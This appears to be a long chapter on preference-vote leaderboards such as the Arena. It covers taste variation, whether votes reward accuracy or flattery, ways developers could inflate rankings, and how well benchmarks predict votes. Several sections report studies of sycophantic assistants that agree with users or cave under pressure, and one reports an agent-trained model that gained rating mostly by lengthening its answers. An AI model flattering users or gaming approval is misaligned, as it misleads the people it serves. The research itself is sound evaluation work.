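A single ranking also averages over people with different tastes. *The Value of Personalization*, also from November 2026, uses 128,317 English-language battles held in 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much those tastes differ. It treats each vote as a choice based on the accuracy of the replies, thirteen features of their style and the models that wrote them, and lets the weight of each factor vary between users.

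Accuracy mattered most to the average user, but an estimated 16 percent of users gave it no weight. A user with average tastes preferred a reply with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54 percent of the time, but 42 percent of users preferred no table. About 46 percent disliked emoji, and 9 percent preferred shorter replies. With ten models to choose from, the model that is best on average would not be the best one for 53 percent of users.

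The study then simulated a service that generates a reply from all ten models and picks one for each user. Against replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, replies chosen by the prompt alone won 54 percent of the time, and replies chosen by the prompt and the user's tastes won 65 percent. Some of that improvement came from having ten replies to choose from, since choosing by the prompt and the user's tastes still won 61 percent of the time when all ten came from Gemini.

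Differences between the models' averages explained only 9 percent of the variation in accuracy marks. The rest was among replies from the same model, partly because some questions are harder than others. A model's place in the ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether its next reply will be accurate. The models' average marks, which come from an LLM judge and not from the votes, correlate at 0.66 with their benchmark scores.

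The estimates of taste are less certain than one might expect from the number of battles. The study treats every vote as coming from a different person, so someone who wants a table on Monday and a short answer on Tuesday is counted as two people with different tastes. The 16 percent figure also depends on assuming that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10 percent of users mildly prefer less accurate replies fits the data equally well. Still, a company that expects to serve one kind of user would benefit from collecting a few hundred votes from them before relying on the public average.

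### Accuracy, persuasion and flattery

Critics think the votes reward the wrong thing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users asking typical questions.

Mathematics questions have right answers, so votes on them can be checked against correctness. Jung and colleagues found 2,143 battles over such questions in which two LLM judges agreed on whether each reply was correct. In 23 percent of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74 percent of the time. Voters tended to choose the wrong reply on questions about discounts, taxes and square roots, where they would have needed a calculator. When both replies were right, voters still picked a winner 56 percent of the time, so many votes depended on something other than correctness.

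*The Value of Personalization* suggests that voters mostly notice large errors. An average user would prefer a reply marked 7 for accuracy to one marked 3 about 73 percent of the time, but would prefer a perfect 10 to a 7 only 57 percent of the time. Length matters more than that last difference, since the user would prefer a reply that is one standard deviation longer 60 percent of the time. As models improve and make fewer large errors, accuracy may therefore decide fewer votes and style may decide more.

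Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge assess the user's claim and how much the reply agreed with it in 12,759 examples from the Arena. The winning reply agreed with the user more than the losing one did in 28.4 percent of cases and less in 19.8 percent. The two replies agreed equally in the other 51.8 percent, so voters don't reward agreement very strongly overall.

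The gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. The second figure is uncertain because the category may have only slightly more than 100 examples, the study's cutoff for reporting, and the margin of error would then be about 13 points. In a dataset of comparisons by raters from five countries, the same gap was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't generally teach models to flatter. That seems right for their three datasets taken together, but the Arena's votes look worse than the average when the user has made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, which is where agreement does the most harm.

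Experiments can separate the assistant's behaviour from the kind of question people ask. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of an assistant built on the same OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first finished with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the one with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for the most agreeable one.

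They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one and found it less respectful than any of the others. Neither agreeable version, despite its extra flattery, scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

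Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the accurate version expressed it. They also measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed, so the experiment doesn't show anyone choosing a false answer over a true one. But it does show that tuning a model only for approval could easily make it less resistant to pressure.

Another experiment more closely resembled an Arena vote. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose which to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

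Defenders of voting reply that nothing is better than the user's own judgement for open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Lambert adds that a company like Meta has to give people what they actually want, which can differ from what they say they want, though he thinks few organisations have to do this. The defenders' reply is convincing for a poem or a birthday message, where an expert's dislike matters little if the person who asked for it is happy with it.

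The case for relying on votes is much weaker when someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister. That question has no answer key either, and the person asking is badly placed to notice flattery. On political disputes, the votes may partly record the voters' politics. Jung and colleagues found 81 decided battles in which one reply took a side and the other presented several views. The one-sided reply won 54 percent of them, but 81 battles are too few to show a preference either way.

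Many open-ended requests also involve facts that someone can check. An appealing travel plan, for example, can still include a museum on a day it is closed. At the experts' pace of about four minutes a battle, checking the Arena's first 240,000 votes would have taken 16,000 hours. Checking a random 500 would take about 33 hours and would be enough to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, how often voters had preferred the less accurate reply.

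## Protecting a preference ranking from selective testing and manipulation

A developer could raise a model's place on the Arena without improving the model, even if every voter were careful and honest. The reward is large because, as Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the scores influence billions of dollars of investment. The simplest method is to test many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

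### Publishing the best of many scores

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the Arena tested "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the version people could download. After users raised questions, the Arena published more than 2,000 battle results and added the downloadable version. Willison (2025) quotes its statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

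Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in the run-up to the release, and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Google had tested 10, and academic labs none. In private testing, a developer submits a variant under a codename, the site collects votes and tells the developer the score, and the developer decides which variant to release. The public never sees the other scores. The counts are estimates, because the site doesn't disclose who owns a codenamed model. The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the Arena.

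Choosing the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a chance error, whose typical size is the standard error. A single score has a 93.3 percent chance of landing less than 1.5 standard errors above the truth. The chance that ten scores all do so is 0.933^10, or about 50 percent, so the best of ten is as likely as not to be at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

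For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error is roughly 347 / √(number of votes) points, which gives about 11 points with 1,000 votes and 6 with 3,000. The table converts the average inflation into points.

| Equal variants tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

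A gain of 17 points is half the distance between first and fifteenth place on the text board of November 2026.

Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger gain, but the second version of their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. These can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score. The gain also depends on how much the variants' scores differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from 10 variants requires 65, which seems too much for versions of one model.

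In its reply to the paper, Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to real votes. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so Arena's figure is about right for equally good variants.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right, because two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

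Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. Private testing is more valuable when the variants really differ. Suppose the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The best score will average about 29 points above the mean of the ten, with 19 of those points coming from real strength and 10 from luck.

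Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The 19 points are real in the sense that voters do prefer the chosen variant. However, a lab that submits only one model can't choose among variants this way. The chosen variant may also suit Arena's voters better than a company's customers, which was the worry about Llama 4.

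New votes gradually remove the part of a score's inflation that comes from luck. If a model starts with 1,000 private votes that inflate its score by 17 points, another 2,000 votes after its release will reduce the inflation to about 6 points. Discarding the private votes, as Arena did with Claude Fable 5's older votes, removes the inflation immediately.

### Training on the Arena's requests

A developer whose models appear in more battles sees more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 percent.

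Part of the difference came from how often the site chose each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3 percent. Private variants add to the imbalance. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

Arena disputed an earlier claim that open models had only 8.8 percent of the data, and gave the official figure as 40.9 percent. The two open categories in the second version of the paper add up to 38.6 percent, so little of that disagreement remains. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This is a reasonable policy for a website, but those labs still end up with more data.

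Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. In Cohere's data, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on equally large sets of examples. They had GPT-4o compare each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

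| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent is a relative gain of 112 percent. In Arena points, it would turn a deficit of about 205 into a tie. Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed test and an LLM judge, with no human votes, so it doesn't show what would happen on the live site.

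The objection to the exact size of the gain is fair, but a more basic problem is that the gain may not be overfitting. Practice on real requests could make a model better at answering real requests anywhere, and MMLU wouldn't reveal this because it is a multiple-choice test. Comparing the three copies on open-ended requests from another source would test whether the improvement carries over. The experiment shows that access to this data is valuable, so its unequal distribution is a problem for smaller labs even if the resulting models are better.

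### Retiring models without saying so

The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. The share was fairly similar across groups, at 80 percent of proprietary models, 88 percent of open-weight models and 89 percent of fully open-source models.

Retiring models can distort a ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. English fell from over 80 percent of prompts in April 2023 to a little over half in January 2025. A model that retired early keeps a score based on the older mix, and the results of the models compared with it also reflect that mix.

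Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model can distort a ranking when the mix of tasks changes. They used four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90 percent of battles on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. When the battles shifted from the first kind to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the order of the models, partly because B kept its early wins over D and avoided the later losses. Real pairs of models rarely reverse that sharply, so the simulation shows how the error arises but can't be used to estimate its size on the Arena.

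### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an unstated policy that favoured a few developers. Arena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which a small lab could easily have missed in the old rules.

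In its new policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) kept private testing. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and, starting in July, to release all the votes behind the leaderboard.

By October 2026, Arena had changed its rules again. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score is now "preliminary" if voters tested the model anonymously before its release, regardless of how many variants were tested. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the policy no longer says how many that is. Arena promises to release only "a fraction" of its data. Up to 80 percent of battles may include an unreleased model, so much of the voters' effort can go to private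 testing.

Since at least April 2026, Arena has addressed the problem in the Llama 4 case by requiring developers who offer a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version.

Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every variant's score permanently, or the paper's suggestion of a limit such as three variants at a time. Arena defends private testing in its FAQ by saying that companies would otherwise choose between variants internally, without public feedback. It could keep that benefit and still publish how many variants each developer tested and how many votes each variant received, so that readers could estimate the score inflation.

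Arena also has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, because they are among its customers. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback. LMArena described the customers as enterprises, model labs and developers, and offered them in-depth results and samples of the feedback. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 this business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

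The companies that Arena ranks are therefore among its customers. Arena now has more to lose by requiring them to publish their failed variants, because that rule would make private testing less attractive to them. This doesn't mean that they can buy a higher score. Outsiders can use the released votes to check Arena's arithmetic, but they can't find out which scores a developer chose not to publish.

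### Why Bradley-Terry scores behave like a Borda count

Other kinds of manipulation exploit how the Arena turns votes into scores. Fleisig and colleagues explain them using the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

Suppose five voters rank three models. Three voters prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A.

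| | Points from the first three voters | Points from the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, even though three of the five voters prefer A to both of the others. If C had not taken part, A would have won by three votes to two.

Bradley-Terry scores rank models in the same order as the Borda count if every pair of models has equally many battles. As explained earlier, the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If B has a higher score than A, the formula gives B a better chance than A against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against A. B therefore has more predicted wins than A, and so more actual wins. This means the scores rank models by total wins, as the Borda count does.

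With 100 battles for each pair in this example, A wins 120 times, B 140 times and C 40 times. B leads A by about 53 points. If C is removed, A leads B by 70 points, even though the voters' opinions of A and B are the same in both cases.

### Strategic votes, added models and chosen prompts

This example shows three kinds of manipulation. In *strategic nomination*, B's developer can gain first place by getting C onto the leaderboard. In *strategic voting*, A's supporters can vote for C over B even though they think B is better. If they do this in 21 of the 100 battles between B and C, B's total falls to 119 wins and A regains first place, although A isn't in any of those battles. In *strategic prompting*, B's supporters can vote honestly but keep asking the kind of question that B answers best.

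Fleisig and colleagues simulated all three on a released set of more than 100,000 Arena votes, which covered 55 models.

| Manipulation | What they added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 battles on favourable prompts | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

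Nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places. When Fleisig and colleagues combined it with prompting, only nine models rose by more than ten. Models just below a cluster of similar scores were easier to move because a few extra points took them past several others at once. Models already in second to fourth place were hard to move.

The figure for prompting may be somewhat too high. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked best, then added copies of existing battles in that language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place through prompts in Hungarian, and another from 46th to 32nd through prompts in Scots. But a language needed only 20 battles to qualify, so a model may have ranked best in a language partly by luck. The same selection effect inflates the best of many private scores. Luck in rare languages can't be the whole explanation, though, because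 models also rose by up to 14 places when the researchers used broader categories such as mathematics and creativity.

Larger boards are harder to manipulate because the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the board's total votes. In the simulation, moving a model up two or three places took less than 2 percent of the votes. Two percent would be about 185,000 votes on the November 2026 text board, which is a lot to cast unnoticed, but only about 1,000 on the December 2025 board that had 51,497 votes. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on the live site, and their main results for strategic voting assume that voters know which models they are judging.

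A model's rank also depends on which other models are included, even when nobody is trying to influence the ranking. Including or leaving out one developer's whole family of models moved the others by up to four places. Anyone running a small preference study should therefore decide which models to include before seeing the votes.

### Defending the ranking

To counter strategic voting, LMArena's 2025 policy lists checks for automated traffic and a daily limit on votes from each network address. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest requiring verified accounts and looking for people whose votes always help the same model. They would stop visitors from viewing many battles without voting, because manipulators can do this to save their votes for the battles that matter most. Requiring a login would probably put off some honest voters too, and a large group that mixes honest and strategic votes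 would still be hard to detect.

A simple defence against strategic nomination is to limit how many similar models a developer can submit. Arena's rule that the leaderboard lists only models from their original developers should also help, since it stops a developer from entering copies of a rival's model, though a developer can still release several versions of its own.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested changing the scoring to a harmonic Borda count, in which a first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3. In the five-voter example, A would get 3 + 2/3, or about 3.67 points, and B would get 3/2 + 2, or 3.5. A would win even with C on the ballot, because beating a weak model adds fewer points.

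Arena voters never rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. In real elections, Kiribati has used the standard Borda count and Nauru the harmonic one. Political scientists found that politicians tried similar tactics in both countries but had much less success in Nauru.

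Strategic prompting is the hardest form of manipulation to detect because every vote is honest. Evaluators can counter it by grouping prompts by language or topic and fixing each group's weight in the final score. Extra Hungarian prompts then make the Hungarian results more precise without making them count for more. Fleisig and colleagues propose equal weights, but these would give Scots as much influence as English. An evaluator who knows what the intended users ask can weight the groups accordingly.

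### How many votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on very few votes without any manipulation. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, 2026) looked for the smallest number of changed votes that would put a different model first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the result. They stopped after changing 5 percent of the votes.

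| Votes | Total | Reversed | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | No change |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | No change |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | No change |

Three votes out of 57,477 sounds alarming, but it mainly means that the top two models were nearly tied. For a model that wins about half its battles, one extra win is worth roughly 695 / *N* points, where *N* is its number of votes. Reversing a battle between the top two takes a win from one and gives it to the other, so if they have equally many votes,

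reversals needed ≈ gap in points × *N* / 1390

The models in the text data had about 1,800 votes each on average. Three reversals would close a gap of only about 2 points between two such models, and an even smaller gap if they had more votes than average. Readers can already tell from the confidence intervals not to trust a gap that small.

Most of the ranking was much steadier. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and changing votes at random had almost no effect. An outsider can't reverse or remove other people's votes, so the column for added votes is the most relevant to manipulation.

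Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which two neighbouring models had to swap places and end up with confidence intervals that no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but 12 reversals were enough for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the text data. With ordinary 95 percent intervals, that is possible only if each model has about 150 votes, far below Arena's current minimum of 1,000.

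Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the text data, along with its 6.2 percent of the votes, 28 other models moved by up to ten positions. An evaluator who has to drop a model should therefore publish the ranking both with and without it.

The formula for reversals also helps when reporting a close result. The top two models on the November 2026 text board were 7 points apart. If each had 10,000 votes, reversing about 50 votes would erase that lead. An evaluator can publish this number next to the ranking, and should call the two models tied if a few enthusiastic users could have cast that many votes.

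## Comparing suite scores with human votes

A developer can run a task suite on a new model for a few dollars, while collecting enough votes is slow and expensive. The suite can substitute for the votes only if the two rank models in a similar order. To check this, an evaluator needs suite scores and votes for the same model versions. Matching models by name isn't enough, as the Llama 4 case showed.

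### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the models on each evaluation, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and calculates

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1 and unrelated orders give about 0.

A number like 0.7 is hard to picture, so *EvalBuilder* (2026) also reports pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that both evaluations put in the same order. Kendall's tau, another common measure, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. *Benchmark^2* (2026) calls a tau above 0.7 high and one between 0.4 and 0.7 moderate. These labels don't apply to Spearman's measure, which usually gives a larger number for the same rankings.

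A correlation also needs an interval, because a different choice of models would have given a different result. A standard approximation converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3) and converts both ends back. With few models the interval is very wide. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared standard benchmarks with human judgements on only four models, all from the Llama 2 Chat family. Four models can come in 24 orders, so an unrelated benchmark would match the human ranking perfectly one time in 24.

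The votes must also be precise enough to separate the models. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive AI writing, found a rank correlation of −0.07 between its automatic score and people's votes on 18 models. The interval, from −0.52 to 0.41, is too wide to show that the two are unrelated. A simulation in which all 18 models were equally good produced ratings spread almost as widely as the real ones. The votes had therefore hardly ranked the models, which left little to compare the automatic score with.

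### Ten models trained from the same base

*RSI Arena* compared benchmark scores with human votes for ten new models in October 2026. Ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, each had up to six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Each agent could use 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time and $300 of credit for its own running costs. The agents chose the training data and wrote the training code, and they were not given a benchmark to aim for. All ten models have about 30 billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them, as it often can on public leaderboards.

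The researchers ran 20 benchmarks and rescaled each score to measure progress from the base model (0) to NVIDIA's own assistant version (100). A model's overall progress is its median rescaled score on the 12 capability tests where NVIDIA's version led the base model by more than 10 points before rescaling.

Over four days, visitors to a conference in San Francisco and to a website voted on pairs of anonymous replies. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both replies. They also planted off-topic replies to check attention, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Of the 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the checks, and the ratings use the 795 of those that came from comparisons without web search.

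| Model trained by | Benchmark progress | Rank | Rating from votes | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1 | 1161 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 2 | 983 | 5 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 3 | 1064 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 4 | 1043 | 3 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 5 | 913 | 9 | 16 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 6 | 992 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 7 | 967 | 6 | 1 |
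| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 8 | 796 | 10 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 9 | 962 | 7 | 4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 10 | 936 | 8 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 44, so the rank correlation is 1 − 264/990, or 0.73. The benchmark scores and the human votes put 36 of the 45 pairs of models (80 percent) in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.6.

With ten models, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The benchmarks would be nearly useless for predicting votes if the true correlation were 0.2, but could replace most voting if it were 0.9. The interval excludes zero but leaves the strength of the relationship largely uncertain. Another study found a correlation of 0.66 across 106 models. The same formula gives an interval of about 0.54 to 0.76, so its result is more informative.

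Noise in the votes probably lowered the correlation. After style control, six of the ten ratings lay between 981 and 1038, each with a margin of error of roughly 45 points either way. Their order is therefore partly due to chance, and no benchmark could have predicted it reliably.

Individual benchmarks differed enormously in how well they matched the votes.

| Measure | Rank correlation with votes |
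|---|---|
| WildBench (real users' requests, LLM judge) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult Arena prompts, LLM judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of the model's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.77 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

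With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The correlation for WildBench is well above that, with a confidence interval of about 0.8 to 0.99. The correlation for BIG-Bench Extra Hard is less reliable than it looks, because the ten models' scores, which are harmonic means, ranged only from 2.5 to 3.9, and a change of a few tenths of a point could reorder them. For the new versions that the agents later trained, the correlation between published scores and ratings is only about 0.5.

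The low correlation for AIME depends heavily on one model. The version trained by Muse Spark 1.3, which learned from long reasoning traces, scored 66.7 percent, while the next best scored 20.0 and three scored zero. In 8.6 percent of its replies to voters, its reasoning used up the available space and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Leaving this model out raises the AIME correlation from 0.10 to 0.45, though the HMMT correlation stays slightly negative. Both contests were too hard to rank most of the other models, so the low correlations are weak evidence that voters don't care about mathematical ability.

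### Answer length and further training

A model's answer length predicted its rating slightly better than its overall benchmark progress did. The longer reply won 72 percent of the votes with a winner. This share was 57 percent when the two replies were nearly equal in length and 81 percent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Style control hardly changed the correlation between benchmark scores and votes, which went from 0.73 to 0.72. But the adjusted ratings still correlated with answer length, also at 0.72. The longer answers may have been better, or the adjustment may have been too weak, since 795 votes are too few to estimate the effect of length precisely.

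In a second stage, *RSI Arena* gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had ranked last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. Its new version had a median answer of 508 tokens and gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. Across the ten models, changes in benchmark progress and rating had a correlation of −0.19.

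The correlation between benchmark progress and the unadjusted ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.19, possibly in part because the models became more alike. The gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 365 points to 133, so chance had more influence on the order. Formatting also lowered the benchmark progress of the new model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, because the new model left out the required answer line in 1,435 of its 1,584 replies on GPQA Diamond.

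### Votes inside a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers while they worked. Its free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other. The programmer presses one key to accept the top suggestion, presses another to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. The extension waits until both suggestions are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage, and it places them in random order. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

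The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with the Arena's coding board and 0.48 with its general board. Its correlations with three fixed coding tests were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15. Chi and colleagues think that human feedback probably captures aspects of performance that fixed tests don't measure.

That may be right, but ten models are too few to establish it. The interval around 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and the one around 0.10 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. Five of the ten models also had similar strengths, so their order was already uncertain.

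The kind of task could also explain the difference. Most requests in the editor involved filling a gap in existing code, compared with only 2.6 percent of the Arena's coding requests. Chat models learn to write from beginning to end, and many did badly at filling gaps until the researchers changed the prompt. On a fixed test of gap-filling, the change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1 to 73.0 percent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 7.4 to 49 percent. Comparing the votes with scores on that test would have been fairer, because both would have measured the same skill.

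Studies of smaller languages also suggest that a suite has to match what voters ask for. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that Basque benchmarks had a correlation above 0.80 with votes on Basque conversations, while Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), the correlation with human votes was 0.85 for school-style exams in Estonian and 0.79 for a test of word definitions.

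### Arena-Hard

A cheap way to predict votes is to keep the users' prompts and replace the voters with an LLM judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from 200,000 Arena prompts. The team removed duplicates, long conversations and non-English prompts, then used software to sort the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific, needing expert knowledge and requiring problem-solving. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics whose prompts had a low average, and took two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

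To score a model, the judge compares the model's replies to these 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. It writes its own solution first, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the replies in swapped positions, in case it favours one position. The evaluation costs about $20 per model. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking one model on the Arena would cost about $2,936 if each vote cost five cents.

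On 20 leading models, Arena-Hard had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Arena's English ranking. The often quoted figure of 98.6 percent comes from a narrower comparison that uses only the Arena's hard English prompts and applies style control to both the benchmark and the Arena. The older MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 on the same 20 models, but it could separate only 43 of the 190 pairs of models, because the confidence intervals for the other 147 overlapped. Arena-Hard separated 166. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model needs a test that can separate them, and rank correlation doesn't measure that.

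The result also depends on the judge. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.71. Selecting hard prompts raised the correlation. When Li and colleagues applied their method to another collection of user requests, scores on the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena, compared with 0.46 for 250 random prompts.

*Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.19 for Arena-Hard on a different set of models. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding of 75.5 percent agreement between Arena-Hard and the Arena on pairs of models, which would normally go with a much higher rank correlation. The 0.85 in *RSI Arena* is better evidence that the method still works, because it comes from an updated version of the test and models that didn't exist in 2024.

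### MixEval

MixEval avoids an LLM judge's preferences by using questions with answer keys. Ni and colleagues trained a model that found about 2 million questions people had typed on the web. They matched a sample of these with the most similar questions from 18 existing benchmarks, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They measured similarity by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The resulting suite has 4,000 questions on roughly the topics that people ask about.

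The rank correlation with the Arena was 0.93 for the full suite and 0.96 for a harder subset of 1,000 questions. Random questions from the same benchmarks in the same proportions gave much lower correlations, so the matching itself helped. The team can also draw a new version within a minute by sampling other web questions. This changes about 85 percent of the questions but typically moves a model's score by less than half a point. Contamination is still possible because the new questions also come from old public benchmarks.

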